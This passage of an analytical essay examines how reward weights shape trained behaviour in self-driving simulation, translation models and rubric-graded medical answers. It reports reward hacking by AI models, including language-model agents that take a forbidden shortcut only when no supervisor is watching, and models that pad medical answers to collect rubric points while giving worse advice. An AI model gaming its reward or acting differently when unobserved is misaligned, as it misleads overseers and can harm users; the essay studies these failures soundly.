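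Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty and gradually raise it to its proper value. How low the penalty must be to get a policy driving depends on the policy's skill, but the harm done by a crash does not. If a developer leaves the penalty low, a value chosen to help training also determines how much crash risk the reward accepts.

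In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept the collision penalty small so that the car wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. Completing the route earns 100 points. A collision subtracts one point and ends the trip. Crashing halfway therefore scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0, so this reward has the same fault as the seven from the survey.

Yet the trained car hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier system with a more complicated reward. CaRL also had 30 times as much training data, so the reward can't explain the whole difference. But the reward penalizes crashes more than it appears to, because a car that crashes halfway also loses the 50 points it could have earned on the rest of the route. This extra loss shrinks as the car approaches its destination, and a car that crashes with 99% of the route complete loses only two points.

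A high crash penalty can keep a car parked, and so can rewards it earns without moving. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with Roach's reward on larger batches of data, the car stopped driving on many routes and collected points for being in the right position and facing the right way.

An indifference point therefore doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. The clearest evidence comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, in which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated traffic. The policy controlled every road user, and each had random reward weights, so some drove cautiously and others tended to run red lights. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

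*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) used rewards modelled on that system. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points. With a collision weight in the middle of the paper's range, a crash at 36 km/h subtracts one point, as much as four waypoints earn. A skilled driver has little reason to accept a crash in exchange for waypoints, since it can usually reach them without crashing.

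The exchange rate matters when the car can't make the trip without risk. Suppose a storm gives the car in the 10 km example a 10% chance of crashing. Driving earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so a policy that maximises the reward will set off, even though many people would stay at home.

### Crash penalties since 2025

Recent papers still use low penalties. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. The table applies Knox and colleagues' method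 to these numbers, ignoring smaller terms such as speed and comfort and assuming a crash ends the trip.

| | Crashes offset by one arrival | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 2 | 67% of trips end in a crash |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle | 2.5 | 71% |
| The same reward, pedestrian or cyclist | 1.7 | 63% |
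| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1.3 | 57% |

These three rewards aren't a representative sample, but all are more lenient than the 2018 intersection reward. The self-play reward is even more lenient than the table shows, because its trips continue after a collision. A car that hits another and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, while a car that never moves scores 0. Agents trained with this reward still reached the goal 99.8% of the time in unseen scenes.

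The ethics-aware reward is unusual because it has severity tiers for collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the simplest and most common penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They prefer penalties that reflect severity, and cite the crowd reward, whose penalty grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the speed from 18 to 36 km/h almost quadruples the penalty.

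Tiers bring back the problem of exchange rates. In the ethics-aware reward, hitting two pedestrians carries the same penalty as hitting three vehicles. The penalty for leaving the road is 15 points, so a car that must either swerve off an otherwise empty road or hit another vehicle gets a smaller penalty for hitting the vehicle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as a collision, while the nuPlan benchmark does not penalize it at all.

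Some recent rewards avoid trading a crash for progress. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second segments and replaces a segment's entire score with −5 if the car crashes. Progress before the impact can't reduce the penalty, so a crash scores worse than standing still safely.

Other designs make the collision penalty adjustable. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), arriving earns 1 point and a collision at 36 km/h loses between 1 and 4 points, depending on an input to the policy. If a collision ended the trip, the indifference point would range from one crash in two trips to one in five. Even the strictest setting accepts far more crashes than any human standard, but a wider range of penalties could in principle include one that meets such a standard.

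All of these results come from simulation, and Jaeger and colleagues say researchers still need to show that such training transfers to real cars.

### Wrong weights and more capable models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what policies learn from faulty rewards. They built nine such rewards, or proxies, for simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, using neural networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

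Four of the nine proxies measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight:

| Simulation | Underweighted penalty | Did larger networks get a lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| COVID response | Harm to health | No |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement | No |

The other five proxies left out a goal, replaced it with a different measure or monitored only part of the system. Larger networks did worse on the true reward in four of those five. In one case, the proxy used average speed instead of commuting time. Small networks learned to merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped their car on the slip road so that the motorway traffic didn't have to slow down.

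In this small set of tests, a wrong weight did less damage than a missing or substituted goal. One likely reason is that a weight matters only where the goals conflict.

When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid policy for longer on the same proxy reward, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A developer who tuned the weights in short training runs could have stopped before the fall and concluded that the weights were safe. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have revealed the problem either, because the two were strongly positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined.

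Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) returned to these simulations in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They argue that designers often misjudge how much small rewards add up over a long run. Their method keeps the faulty reward and learns a correction from comparisons between the trained policy and a safe reference policy. It needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a statistical model supplied the preferences in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method works with people who are unsure how heavily to penalize a crash or a lane change.

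Language models show a similar gap between proxy and true reward, although the effect of size is less clear. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the risk grows directly with a model's capabilities. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small text-based grid puzzles. In one puzzle, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden true reward always counts it as a violation.

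After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points on the visible reward and 10 on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training had not finished. The hidden reward was therefore higher for the larger model, and the gap stayed at 15 points, whereas in Pan and colleagues' worst cases the true reward fell as networks grew. This fault is also more extreme than a low weight, because the violation carries no penalty without a supervisor.

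Another puzzle reproduces the problem of the car behind an obstacle. The model has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Each step loses one point, and entering the water ends the attempt. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, partly because they misidentified it as the goal and partly because drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering around. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal, but other runs didn't reliably produce this result.

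## Training translation models on weighted errors

Driving rewards differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what effect any single weight had. Translation allows a closer comparison because one research group trained the same model with five sets of severity weights. The models' scores don't correspond to the ratios between the weights.

### Five severity maps

Ramos and colleagues wanted a reward more detailed than one score per sentence. Two translations can both score 70 although one has several scattered minor errors and the other has major ones, and the score doesn't show which words to change. Their training works word by word:

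1. The model translates a sentence.
2. xCOMET, an automatic evaluator, marks the parts it considers wrong and labels each one minor, major or critical.
3. A *severity map* converts each label into a number. Every word in a marked part gets the same number, and unmarked words get the number for "correct".
4. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusts the model to earn a higher total.

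The comparison of maps started from NLLB, a multilingual translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, after ordinary fine-tuning on 242,000 English–French examples. COMET22, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, gave that model 86.01 before any reinforcement learning. These are the scores afterwards:

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
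| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

Only the custom map improved on the starting score. Ramos and colleagues conclude that gradual steps between the values help, while abrupt ones make learning unstable. But the reversed custom map, which has the same step sizes in the opposite order, scored 1.27 points lower than the custom map. It also did no better than the MQM map, which drops by 20 points between major and critical.

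### What each error costs

The maps are easier to compare by how many points a word loses when it is wrong. Under the custom map, a correct word earns 8 points and a word with a minor error earns 4, a loss of 4. The loss is 6 points for a major error and 7 for a critical one.

| Map | Cost of minor, major and critical errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | 4, 6, 7 | 1:1.5:1.75 |
| MQM | 1, 5, 25 | 1:5:25 |
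| Reversed custom | 1, 3, 7 | 1:3:7 |
| Binary | 2, 2, 2 | 1:1:1 |
| Reversed MQM | 20, 24, 25 | 1:1.2:1.25 |

In both the best and worst maps, a critical error weighs less than twice as much as a minor one. The two ratios are similar, yet the maps' scores differ by almost five points. The other three maps have ratios ranging from 1, which makes no distinction between the tiers, to 25, and their scores are within 0.1 of each other. So the ratio alone can't explain the ranking.

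The name "reversed MQM" is also misleading, since the map doesn't keep the relative sizes of MQM's penalties. A map that kept them without negative values would give 25 points for a correct word, 24 for a minor error, 20 for a major one and 0 for a critical one.

These rates apply to each word, whereas MQM's apply to each error. Under the MQM map, a clumsy five-word phrase loses as many points as a one-word major error. Under the custom map, a two-word minor error loses 8 points and a one-word critical error loses 7, so a model trained on that map would gain more by fixing the minor error than by correcting a critical one such as a wrong dose.

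### Length and scale

Adding the same number to every value in a map doesn't change the difference in value between a correct word and an error, but it does change the reward for each word. This matters because the model also chooses how many words to write. Suppose a correct translation has ten words. The model could add two needless words, which xCOMET marks as major errors, or leave out two necessary words, which may go unmarked because xCOMET marks only words that are in the translation.

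| Map | Correct translation | Two needless words added | Two words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | 80 | 84 | 64 |
| MQM | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Reversed custom | −10 | −18 | −8 |
| Binary | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Reversed MQM | 250 | 252 | 200 |

The custom map and the reversed MQM map reward padding, even with wrong words. The reversed custom map rewards omission because every word loses at least a point. Only the binary map ranks the correct translation first, though it would also reward two extra words that xCOMET accepted.

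The incentive to pad doesn't explain the results either, because the custom map did best even though its incentive is relatively stronger. Under that map, two needless words add 4 points, enough to offset a one-word minor error. Under reversed MQM, they add 2 points, a tenth of what a minor error takes away.

Ramos and colleagues normalized and clipped the rewards to prevent a bias towards length, a step they describe as crucial for good results. If normalization had removed every difference in zero point and scale, the custom and reversed MQM maps would have given almost the same rewards. Clipping can also change how heavily a map weighs one severity against another. A cap of 5, for example, would turn reversed MQM into 5, 5, 1 and 0, giving minor errors the same reward as no error, while the custom map would become 5, 4, 2 and 1.

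The scale of the rewards is another possible explanation. Reversed MQM deducts 20 points for a word with a minor error, five times as many as the custom map and 20 times as many as MQM. Larger rewards can outweigh the penalty for drifting from the original model, and they magnify the effect of the evaluator's mistakes. If xCOMET wrongly marks a correct word as a minor error, the model loses 20 points.

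The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each map changed the exchange rate, the zero point and the scale together. A cleaner test would give correct words 0 points and minor errors −4 in every map, and change only the scores for the higher tiers, comparing −6 and −7 with −20 and −100. It would also need several training runs per map, since the published table has only one score for each and no margin of error.

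### Scores from related metrics

COMET22 belongs to the same family of metrics as xCOMET, which supplied the reward, so a model trained on one may score better on the other without translating better. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a severe case, in which training only on metrics from this family raised their scores while BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, fell rapidly. The model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

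The custom map didn't produce that pattern. Its BLEU score for English–French rose from 45.6 to 46.6. But chrF, which compares sequences of characters, fell from 67.6 to about 60 under all five maps. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training on words may have reduced character-level accuracy. The effect can't be general, because chrF hardly changed when they used the custom map on a much larger English–German dataset. Length incentives are also an unlikely cause, since the drop was about the same whether a map rewarded or penalized extra words.

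Human ratings support word-level training less than the metrics do. For English–German, word-level training beat sentence-level training by 1.2 points on COMET22, but two professional translators saw no clear difference between the two methods. They rated 200 translations on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave word-level training an average of 66.9 and sentence-level training 66.8, while the other gave them 56.1 and 57.6. Both translators gave lower averages to the model without reinforcement learning, 64.5 and 54.2, so training on xCOMET probably did help.

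Whether word-level training gets better metric scores than sentence-level training also depends on the severity map. For English–French, sentence-level training on xCOMET's error marks scored 86.08 on COMET22. Word-level training scored 87.17 with the custom map but 85.97 with the MQM map.

None of these measurements counts errors by severity. The custom map could have reduced major errors or only minor ones, and COMET22 scores would not show which.

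### Learning from errors that people marked

*Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) presents Training with Annotations, a method that uses errors professional translators had already marked for WMT in 2020 and 2021, rather than an automatic evaluator. The data covers about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations, from roughly ten systems per source text.

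During this training, the model learns from other systems' translations rather than its own. Training raises the probability of the words before the first error and lowers the probability of each marked error. It ignores correct words after an error, because they continue a sentence that the model should not have begun that way.

For a marked error to which the model assigns probability *p*, the quantity to minimize is:

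loss = severity weight × −log(1 − *p*)

The weights are those of Freitag and colleagues, except that a garbled segment counts 5 points instead of 25.

Here *p* is the probability of the whole marked phrase. In the paper's example, a system writes "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". The model processes "disguise" as two pieces, "dis" and "guise". After "dis", "guise" is the natural continuation, so there is little reason to discourage it. Treating the phrase as a unit lets training find the piece that needs to change. It also applies the severity weight once per error, however many words the error covers.

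As in reinforcement learning, though, a high weight has little effect on an error that the model is already unlikely to make. Some of the marked errors are of this kind because other systems produced the translations.

Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The scores come from MetricX, an automatic metric on which lower is better:

| | English–German | Chinese–English |
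|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.203 | 4.938 |
| Imitating every word of the translations | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Leaving out the marked errors | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Also penalizing the errors by severity | 3.325 | 4.088 |
| Also ignoring words after the first error | 2.944 | 4.091 |

Only the fourth row uses the severity weights. In English–German, adding this weighted penalty accounts for about a quarter of the improvement over plain imitation, and ignoring the words after an error accounts for about 60%. In Chinese–English, the penalty made no statistically significant difference. MetricX was trained on the 2020 and 2021 ratings, but the full method also scored higher than plain imitation in both language pairs on a version of COMET that was not trained on those ratings.

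Using the same marks as a total for each translation was less successful. Zhang and colleagues added up the MQM penalties to decide which of two translations was better, which discarded the location of the errors. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other. In English–German, DPO gave a MetricX score of 3.792, worse than imitating every translation regardless of its marks. In Chinese–English, DPO did better than imitation on MetricX but much worse on COMET.

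These experiments support using the location of errors, but they provide little evidence about the severity weights. Every version that penalized marked phrases used weights of 1 and 5, so weights of 1 and 1 might have worked as well.

Having people mark errors is expensive, and the existing marks are on translations from older systems. Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a replacement, but professionals had also marked only 14% of the text it marked as wrong. Newer evaluators, such as the one from Popov and colleagues, agree with experts far more often.

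### Severity-weighted rewards since 2025

Tencent's translation models have moved towards explicit penalties for errors. The reward in *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combined xCOMET with scores from a language model and a bonus for correct terminology. The model began to repeat itself late in training, so the developers added a penalty for repetition. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes the judge used for the next version, which rated accuracy, cultural appropriateness and other qualities separately and combined the ratings using fixed weights.

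*Hy-MT2* (2026) replaced the ratings with an MQM judge. Each translation starts with 100 points and loses 2 to 5 for a minor error or 10 to 20 for a major one. A fatal error, such as writing in the wrong language, reduces the score to 0. The judge chooses the deduction within each range, so a major error can count as much as two to ten minor ones.

The score can't fall below 0, so once deductions reach 100, which can take as few as five major errors, further errors don't lower it. The score also isn't divided by the length of the text, so it would favour short translations, which have fewer opportunities for error. To counter this, *Hy-MT2* subtracts a penalty for any difference in length from a reference translation. A translation 20% longer or shorter than the reference loses the equivalent of 10 points, the same as for the mildest major error.

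These safeguards matter because an error that the evaluator doesn't detect brings no penalty, whatever its weight. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports that a model trained only on an automatic quality score produced 92% of its translations in the wrong language. The scoring model couldn't identify which language the translations were supposed to be in.

The approach in Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) is closer to that of Ramos and colleagues. An evaluator trained on human MQM marks gives each word a reward using the weights from Freitag and colleagues, and the training algorithm adds these to rewards for the whole translation. The other rewards include scores from MetricX and from a judge of whether the text sounds natural.

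Professional translators compared the result with Gemma 3, the general model from which Google had started. These are the MQM penalties for the largest models in five of the ten language pairs:

| | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|
| English to Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| English to Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| English to Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| English to German | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Japanese to English | 11.6 | 13.4 |

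Penalties fell in seven of the ten language pairs, barely changed in the two with German as the target language, and rose for Japanese to English. In that last pair, the model mistranslated more proper names but made fewer errors of other kinds. This resembles the trade an additive score permits, but here it didn't lower the total penalty under these weights. The comparison can't isolate the reward's effect, because TranslateGemma also went through extensive supervised training before the reinforcement learning.

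### The missing count

The MQM penalty can fall even when major errors increase. The 1.6-point improvement for Marathi could mean that the average passage had 1.6 fewer minor errors and the same number of major ones. It could also mean 2.6 fewer minor errors and 0.2 more major ones, since the extra major errors would add one point. Translators had to label the severity of each error to produce these scores, but the report gives only the totals.

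Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PAMT*, come close to supplying the breakdown. They used a language model to mark errors in German-to-English translations by seven existing models and published separate figures for critical, major and minor errors. DeepSeek-V3 had fewer critical errors than GPT-4o (1.57 against 1.74) but more major ones (4.15 against 3.66) and more minor ones (9.25 against 8.73). If minor errors have a weight of 1 and major errors a weight of 5, the two models tie when critical errors have a weight of about 17. For the models they trained, however, they reported errors by type, such as style or terminology, rather than by severity. Their training reward was an average of general quality metrics, with no severity weights, plus a bonus for useful steps in the model's reasoning.

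*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports error counts before and after translated test questions were corrected. A judge marked the errors, and a model rewrote only the faulty parts. The number of items with a major or critical error fell from 1,721 to 170. The same judging procedure guided the corrections and checked them, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences. More importantly, the model's parameters didn't change, so the figures aren't evidence of what a model learns from a weighted reward.

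The evidence still lacks a count of minor, major and critical errors before and after training on a severity-weighted reward. Professionals marked errors in translations from Zhang and colleagues' original model to test the automatic annotator, but the paper has no matching set for the trained model.

The most informative experiment would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in the weight of a major error, say 5 for the first and 10 for the second. If the second copy made fewer major errors and more minor ones, the model would be trading major errors for minor ones, as the weights imply. If both copies made about the same number of each, the choice of weight would matter little for that model, perhaps because the same changes to the model remove both kinds of error.

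The test would have to be fairly large. If each copy made about 200 major errors in 1,000 passages and the errors were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 20. The counts would have to differ by roughly 40 before anyone could confidently attribute the difference to the weights.

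## Rubric rewards and the collection of easy points

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge model checks the answer against it. Developers use rubrics to train models on work that has no single right answer, such as giving medical advice. In three studies from 2026, small models trained on a weighted sum of criteria learned to meet more of them by writing much longer answers. In medicine, judge models that didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the answers the models gave before training. Unlike the translation research, these studies measure improvements and declines separately.

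### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

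Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An essential criterion counts as much as about 3.3 optional ones, but only about 1.4 important ones. A fourth tier, pitfalls, covers mistakes, and an answer earns 0.9 for avoiding one.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but a safe initial dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose earns 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or 81%. An answer that gives the safe dose but omits the calculation steps and the patient's test results earns only 74%, though a doctor would presumably prefer it.

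The judge can also read the whole list, with its importance labels, and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way and found that fixed weights could be hard to tune.

For HealthBench, a test based on 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a number of points, which is negative for undesirable content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score is the sum of the points for every criterion that applies, including the negative ones, divided by the total of the positive points. The paper also reports results from a second method, which gives credit for avoiding undesirable content instead of subtracting points for including it. One model improved from 0.21 to 0.31 with the first method and from 0.47 to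 0.54 with the second. The change looks smaller with the second method, but the answers to any one question keep the same order.

Judges don't always give the same verdict twice. *RAR²* (2026) describes training on HealthBench's criteria and reports that criteria with unstable verdicts supplied more than 40% of the training signal.

### More complete and less correct

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics that language models wrote. They tried two judges and compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three frontier models.

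With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, much of the apparent improvement was false. By the end of medical training, all three panel models rejected 65% of the new credit the judge awarded, up from 39% near the start. For example, the judge often accepted responses that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of the new credit.

The stronger judge didn't solve a second problem. When the panel compared answers to 500 medical questions using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are its average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

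| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics contain. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and only 8.6% to avoiding a fault. Although a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention, it cannot cover every way an answer might be wrong, padded or misleading.

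| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Listing several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Being correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaving something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

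The largest gain was in disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. When each change is weighted by its share, disclaimers raised the score by about 2.9 points out of 100. The model also got worse at omitting what it should leave out, but that lowered the score by only about 0.3 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are correlations from a single training run, and they left experiments with different weights to later work. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where avoiding faults has 22.5% of the weight. The trained model's overall rating fell much less there, from 4.64 to 4.41, and they consider the weaker effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced criteria. But this was the same model, trained on RubricHub, so HealthBench's weights couldn't have influenced how it wrote. The effects are more likely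 weaker because the questions are different.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is an answer's score on HealthBench's criteria for that conversation. *Appropriateness* is its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training. Those criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for instance by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and its grades agree with physicians' grades almost as well as physicians' grades agree with each other.

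The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, using the ordinary weighted sum as the reward. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, even though the reward penalized very long answers. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

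When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which is not to bury a referral to emergency care in a long or unclear text.

The researchers also tested the reward without training anything. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how each edit changed the reward:

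| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Naming an item raised the score eight times as much as deleting the key advice lowered it. That drop is no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so it may be noise in the judge's verdicts.

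One training rubric, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, helps explain this. It has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, earns 8. A model that leaves out the warning signs loses about 4% of the reward, and it can make up most of that by repeating the detail about the accident, which is easy but of little use to the patient.

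Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found a more extreme case after training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical collection. The average answer grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. A judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. The judge rated 47% of the sentences as both necessary and correct before training, and 26% afterwards. When a user asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model gave a full answer, signed off with "Stay well!" and then started answering the question again several times.

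All three studies used small models and RubricHub's medical rubrics, so they are closer to repeats of one experiment than to independent discoveries.

### Would better weights have helped?

Three of the research groups changed the weights and trained again:

| | Change to the weights | Measure | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Critical criteria tripled | Appropriateness | 26.0 | 25.3 |
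| Ryu and colleagues | More weight on avoiding faults | Win rate, RubricHub | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Ryu and colleagues | The same | Win rate, HealthBench | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Importance labels removed | HealthBench score | 37.2% | 38.8% |

None of these changes made much difference, but the tests were weaker than the table suggests.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weights of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and gave criteria about needless tests a weight of −1. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of all criteria. If they started with average weights, tripling them would have raised their share of the positive points to about 38%, so most of the reward would still have come from other criteria. The penalty for a needless test was probably tiny by comparison, since the average criterion in the car accident rubric is worth seven points.

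In the editing experiment, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, so the weight on the advice would have to be about eight times as large for the two to balance. If the weight were only tripled, naming an item would still be worth far more. The estimate is imprecise because the 0.9 is so close to noise, and the researchers didn't repeat the edits with the new weights. Their result is evidence against a modest increase, but not against a factor of 10, or the factor of 25 that separates minor from critical errors in MQM. Even a weight that large would have no effect when all the answers being compared give the key advice or all omit it.

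Ryu and colleagues had the judge set a new weight for every criterion about avoiding a fault each time it scored an answer, instead of using a fixed multiplier. The judge's instructions allowed weights several times higher than any on the original list, but the paper gives no figures for the weights it set. The criteria about avoiding faults began with less than a tenth of the total weight. Tripling their weights would have raised that share to about 22%, and they would have had to be multiplied by more than ten to equal the weight of the rest of the rubric.

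The judge also considered each answer when setting the weights, so two answers to the same question could be scored with different weights. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge can set sensible penalties case by case, and provides little evidence about any particular weighting. The answers stayed above 9,000 characters. Ryu and colleagues didn't report how often this model committed the faults that now carried larger penalties, which would have been the most direct evidence of an effect.

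The small improvement that Gunjal and colleagues saw after removing the importance labels is also hard to interpret because they measured it with the HealthBench score, which measures coverage. The later studies found that coverage can rise while the advice gets worse, so this test can't show whether the labels protect the most important advice.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, compared ways of weighting rubrics for the safety of AI agents that use software tools. Their rubrics cover tool choice, tool inputs, the safety of the final response and helpfulness. They trained three models with fixed weights for these four categories, and again with weights that a judge chose for each task. Safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher with the fixed weights, and performance on ordinary tool-use tasks differed by at most one point.

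The two sets of weights led to much the same result, but both were presumably sensible and they may have been similar. Removing a category, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, had a much larger effect. Without the category for response safety, the safety score fell by 12 points to 72.1. Without the one for tool inputs, safety rose by 6.2 points but performance on ordinary tasks fell by 3.8. The rubrics also contain some strict criteria that penalize a whole category when the agent violates them, so the reward isn't purely a weighted sum.

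None of these studies gave the same critical criteria weights of, say, 3, 10 and 25 and compared the trained models.

### Scoring the criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had more success with changing how the reward combined the criteria. In one version, the criteria kept their original wording but were sorted into groups, and an answer earned credit for a group only by meeting every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating.

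Their own method, ProRubric, uses two to five groups. A language model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a condition that cancels the credit, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with each trained model's figures averaged over three runs:

| | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
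| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, single rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum had lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, or about a third, and the single rating and ProRubric each recovered 38%. Coverage also rose, so these models hadn't avoided the loss by learning less. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved their appropriateness. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave much lower scores overall, but by its scores the three joint methods still recovered 31% to 41% of the loss.

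A version of ProRubric with partial credit scored 36.3, about the same as the strict version, so credit for a group doesn't have to be all or nothing.

ProRubric still adds up the groups, so points earned in one can offset points lost in another. It turns the car accident rubric into four groups, worth 59 points for recognising an emergency, 118 for discussing possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but passes the other three groups earns 75% of the reward. Adding material can still raise the reward, and ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, more than three times the original length.

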